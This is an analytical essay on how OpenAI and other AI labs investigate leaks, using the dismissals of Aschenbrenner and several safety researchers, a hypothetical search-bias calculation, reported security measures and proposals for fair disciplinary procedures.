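In 2024 a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner whether he was loyal to OpenAI. Loyalty doesn't reliably predict who leaks, because a critic may be more careful with secrets than a loyal employee. Aschenbrenner mainly complained that the company did not protect its secrets well enough.

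Once investigators have chosen someone, they have a reason to search widely, because a leaker may have renamed a file or copied its contents into a private message. OpenAI went through all of Aschenbrenner's "digital artifacts". But a wide search is also more likely to turn up something unrelated to the original suspicion. Almost anyone who has written thousands of messages at work has written a few that look bad. A critic's messages may also include complaints about his managers, which can make an innocent disclosure seem hostile.

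### From a finding to a dismissal

An employer that discovers a breach can't easily ignore it, because employees punished for similar breaches could complain of unfairness. OpenAI's investigators found a document more than six months old. Managers may judge such a document differently depending on what they think of its author.

Employers can reasonably punish a second offence more severely, as Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did. Whoever chose the penalty may have seen the HR warning on his file without considering whether it was fair. The warning HR had given him over the memo months earlier could then have contributed to his dismissal in April 2024, even if nobody making that decision held the memo against him.

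The company then has to tell staff why a colleague was dismissed. A short explanation protects his privacy and warns others to be careful, but it can be too vague. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told employees it had fired him for leaking, a word that covers both sending a draft to three researchers and selling model weights to a competitor. A manager who later remembers only that the company dismisses people for leaking may dismiss someone else for another minor breach.

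### A hypothetical company

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom are known critics. Its confidentiality rule is so broad that 40% of employees, critics and non-critics alike, have shared something it technically forbids. The company therefore has 400 offenders, 20 critics and 380 others.

The security team searches the files of all 50 critics and 20 other employees, choosing the critics because they seem the most likely to have leaked something. It catches every offender in that group, 20 critics and 8 others. Critics are 20 of the 28 people caught, or 71%, although they are only 5% of the staff and break the rule no more often than anyone else. A critic who breaks the rule is certain to be caught, while any other offender has about a 2% chance.

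Managers might not notice this bias, because all 28 people did break the rule. Comparing the team's success rates would not reveal it either, since the team found breaches in the same proportion of the critics and the other employees it searched. A manager who looked only at the list of offenders could honestly conclude that critics were bad at keeping secrets, and decide to search them first next time.

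The penalties can make the imbalance worse. If 10 of the 20 critics already have a warning for how they raised a concern, and none of the 8 others do, the company might dismiss those 10 and warn the remaining 18, so that everyone it dismissed would be a critic.

The result is very different if the company chooses whom to search based on a specific leak. Suppose a newspaper prints part of an internal file that 100 employees had opened. If critics were as likely as anyone else to have opened it, about 5 of those 100 are critics. The security team searches all 100 and finds that 2 critics and 38 others have broken the rule at some point.

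| | Critics | Other employees | Critics as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Staff who have broken the rule | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Searched mainly because of criticism | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Caught in that search | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Searched because they opened the leaked file | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Caught in that search | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Most of the 40 breaches found this way would have nothing to do with the newspaper. The company could concentrate on the person who leaked the file and remind the others of the rule.

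Even a search based on a specific leak can catch a disproportionate number of critics. If the leaked file was about safety, safety researchers would be more likely to have opened it, and critics may be common among them. If 20 of the 100 people who opened the file were critics, the team would catch 8 critics and 32 others. Critics would then be 20% of those caught, the same as their share of the people who opened the file. Because that group is the fair comparison, rather than the whole staff, the result would not show bias.

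OpenAI has not said how many people's files it searched in 2024, or why it searched Aschenbrenner's, so the example shows only how an unequal result could arise.

### How OpenAI restricts information and traces leaks

OpenAI began tightening its security in the summer of 2024, a few months after the two dismissals, and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarised a Financial Times report on the changes. Under a policy called "information tenting", which OpenAI used while developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for a sensitive project could discuss it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later adjusted the system.

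The company also began requiring fingerprint scans in some areas and keeping its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. It blocked its systems from reaching outside networks without explicit approval and vetted staff more thoroughly, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November 2026 OpenAI had hired people from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices. Its head of corporate security, in the job since August 2025, was an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years. Anthropic had also recruited from US intelligence agencies, for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and most Meta employees could not enter the building where the company's Superintelligence Lab worked.

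Reuters nevertheless found that information was still widely available inside OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carried the Reuters report. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of the same report, added that some research documents were available through Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared code does not include model weights.

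Wide access makes it harder to investigate a leak fairly. If hundreds of people could have read a leaked detail, the access list hardly narrows the search, and investigators have to rely more on motive and behaviour. If only ten people could have known, investigators have much less reason to wonder who is loyal. Tighter access could therefore protect critics from suspicion as well as secrets from spies. But it may also keep a safety researcher from learning about a dangerous project in time to object to it.

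OpenAI reportedly also uses a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* cites a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed source. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

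This method starts with a leak, so it should be fairer to critics than a search based on loyalty. It could still direct attention towards them, because employees who join a Slack channel to argue against a new model design will be on the list of people who had access if the press reports on that design. Having access is not evidence of leaking, and investigators can still choose a critic from a long list. A security team with such a tool could presumably also search for a person's name as easily as for the text of an article.

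OpenAI's 2026 inquiry into the article about Astra began with a leak and then, by Balesni's account, moved towards people who had Signal chats with Greenblatt. Safety researchers were more likely than most employees to have such chats. This step was reasonable if investigators had good evidence against Greenblatt, but if they suspected him mainly because he had criticised opaque model designs, they were letting criticism guide the search.

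Another OpenAI investigation that autumn began with physical evidence. According to the company's account in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), a specialist team found an audio recorder on 30 September while checking an executive conference room. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. OpenAI contacted the FBI and used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it. On 9 October the company dismissed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him.

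*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint also cites camera footage allegedly showing Alfozan returning to look behind the television. He has not been convicted, and the reported allegations do not involve criticism of OpenAI. Investigators could identify a suspect from a device, footage and computer records without asking what he thought of the company.

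The recorder cannot be why OpenAI examined the phones of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because the company did so about a week before it dismissed the three around 1 October. Discovering the recorder could still have made managers less forgiving when they chose the penalty.

### The case for strict enforcement

The best argument for strict enforcement is that OpenAI's secrets are extremely valuable, a leak cannot be undone, and a researcher's good intentions do not reduce the damage.

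Foreign states are also trying to obtain these secrets, and an employee may not recognise their agents. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario that OpenAI has used to train its staff, in which a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an employee and asks about work. Anthropic warned in a filing with the US financial regulator that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company, and that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined, as Constantin reported.

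On this view, employees should not decide for themselves which outsiders are trustworthy. Even if a researcher chooses his readers well, he depends on them to keep their passwords secure and to be discreet. One of them may forward the draft to a stranger.

Exempting critics from the leak policy would create another weakness. A spy could pose as a worried safety researcher, which would give him an excuse to ask about secret projects, talk to outsiders and use disappearing messages. Other employees would also resent a rule that excused a colleague because he had complained about management.

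Leniency can also hurt critics. Managers who ignore most breaches can still choose to punish any given breach, and employees can't know when they will. Critics would be safer if the company punished the same breach the same way every time.

These are strong reasons to punish serious leaks, whoever is responsible, but they don't justify keeping a rule that a large share of the staff has broken. The hypothetical company would have to punish 400 people to enforce its rule consistently, but it would almost certainly punish only those it happened to search. A narrower rule that few people break would be easier to apply to everyone.

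The threat of espionage also justifies some precautions better than others. Punishing researchers for sharing drafts would not stop someone from hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Regular room checks, access limits and careful vetting address that danger more directly. The recorder case is also not yet proof of foreign spying. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* notes that prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with breaking a federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

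Strict enforcement can damage security if it discourages employees from reporting weaknesses. Reuters's sources said that OpenAI staff had been warning leaders and the board about poor security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to Mediafax, the Reuters report also mentioned Aschenbrenner's 2023 warning. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security. OpenAI has since moved in the direction these employees wanted. In August 2026, an executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of NDTV's unnamed sources.

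### How could a company show that it treats critics fairly?

A company could keep severe penalties for serious leaks and still make it harder for an employee's criticism of the company to affect a case. The safeguards below are meant to do this, though it is unclear how well they would work at an AI company.

Written rules on sharing information with outsiders would reduce the need for informal permission. They should list what must never leave the company, who can approve other material, and which apps employees may use. Anthropic does part of this in its instructions on METR, where it tells employees to share information unless it falls into certain categories, Hindustan Times reported. Such a rule would be too generous for outsiders who have no agreement with the company, but employees can understand it before they act.

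OpenAI says the researchers it dismissed in 2026 broke "clear policies", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. If it gave them written rules on contact with evaluators and they ignored them, it has a good answer to the complaint that they could not have known what was allowed. A useful test of whether rules are clear is whether two employees who read them would reach the same conclusion about the same document. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed about a single line, so the rules of 2023 may have failed that test.

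The company should also compare each case with others before choosing a penalty. HR could describe the breach to a reviewer without the employee's name or complaints, and ask how the company had treated similar breaches. OpenAI said in its October 2026 statement that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Those researchers' messages to the organisations would show whether Korbak and Balesni had done anything unusual.

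That comparison would miss breaches the company never discovered. A security team could estimate how common these are by checking a random sample of shared documents with the employees' names removed. If it found that 40% of staff had broken the rule, managers would have reason to rewrite it before dismissing anyone for a minor breach. Before opening an employee's files, investigators should also record why they are searching that person. Otherwise, they may later treat whatever they find as the reason for the search.

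Someone the employee has not criticised should make the final decision. Managers who feel embarrassed by a critic may struggle to judge his mistakes fairly. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak recalled that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Korbak had been raising concerns about how OpenAI monitored its agents, a subject close to that executive's job. The head of safety may only have delivered the decision, but OpenAI should be able to say who made it.

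Independence is harder to arrange when an employee criticizes the chief executive, because nearly everyone else at the company works for him. A committee of directors or an outside lawyer could decide such cases. Neither would be fully independent, because both would rely on evidence the company's staff gathered, but they would have less reason to take the criticism personally.

An employer should also promise not to punish employees for reporting a concern to the board, and not to count such a report against them later. The second promise matters most in Aschenbrenner's case. If OpenAI had disregarded the HR warning, it could still have punished him for the brainstorming document, but as a first offence. A company can separately punish an employee who threatens someone or makes up evidence in a report.

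Before a dismissal becomes final, the employee should receive written reasons and have a chance to respond. The reasons should state which rule the employee allegedly broke, what information they shared, with whom and when. By Korbak's account, OpenAI fell well short of this. A company can give such reasons without revealing secrets, because it can refer to a document by its title and the employee has already seen it. The risk of a lawsuit is harder to avoid, but if the company has a good case, a reason recorded at the time will help its defence.
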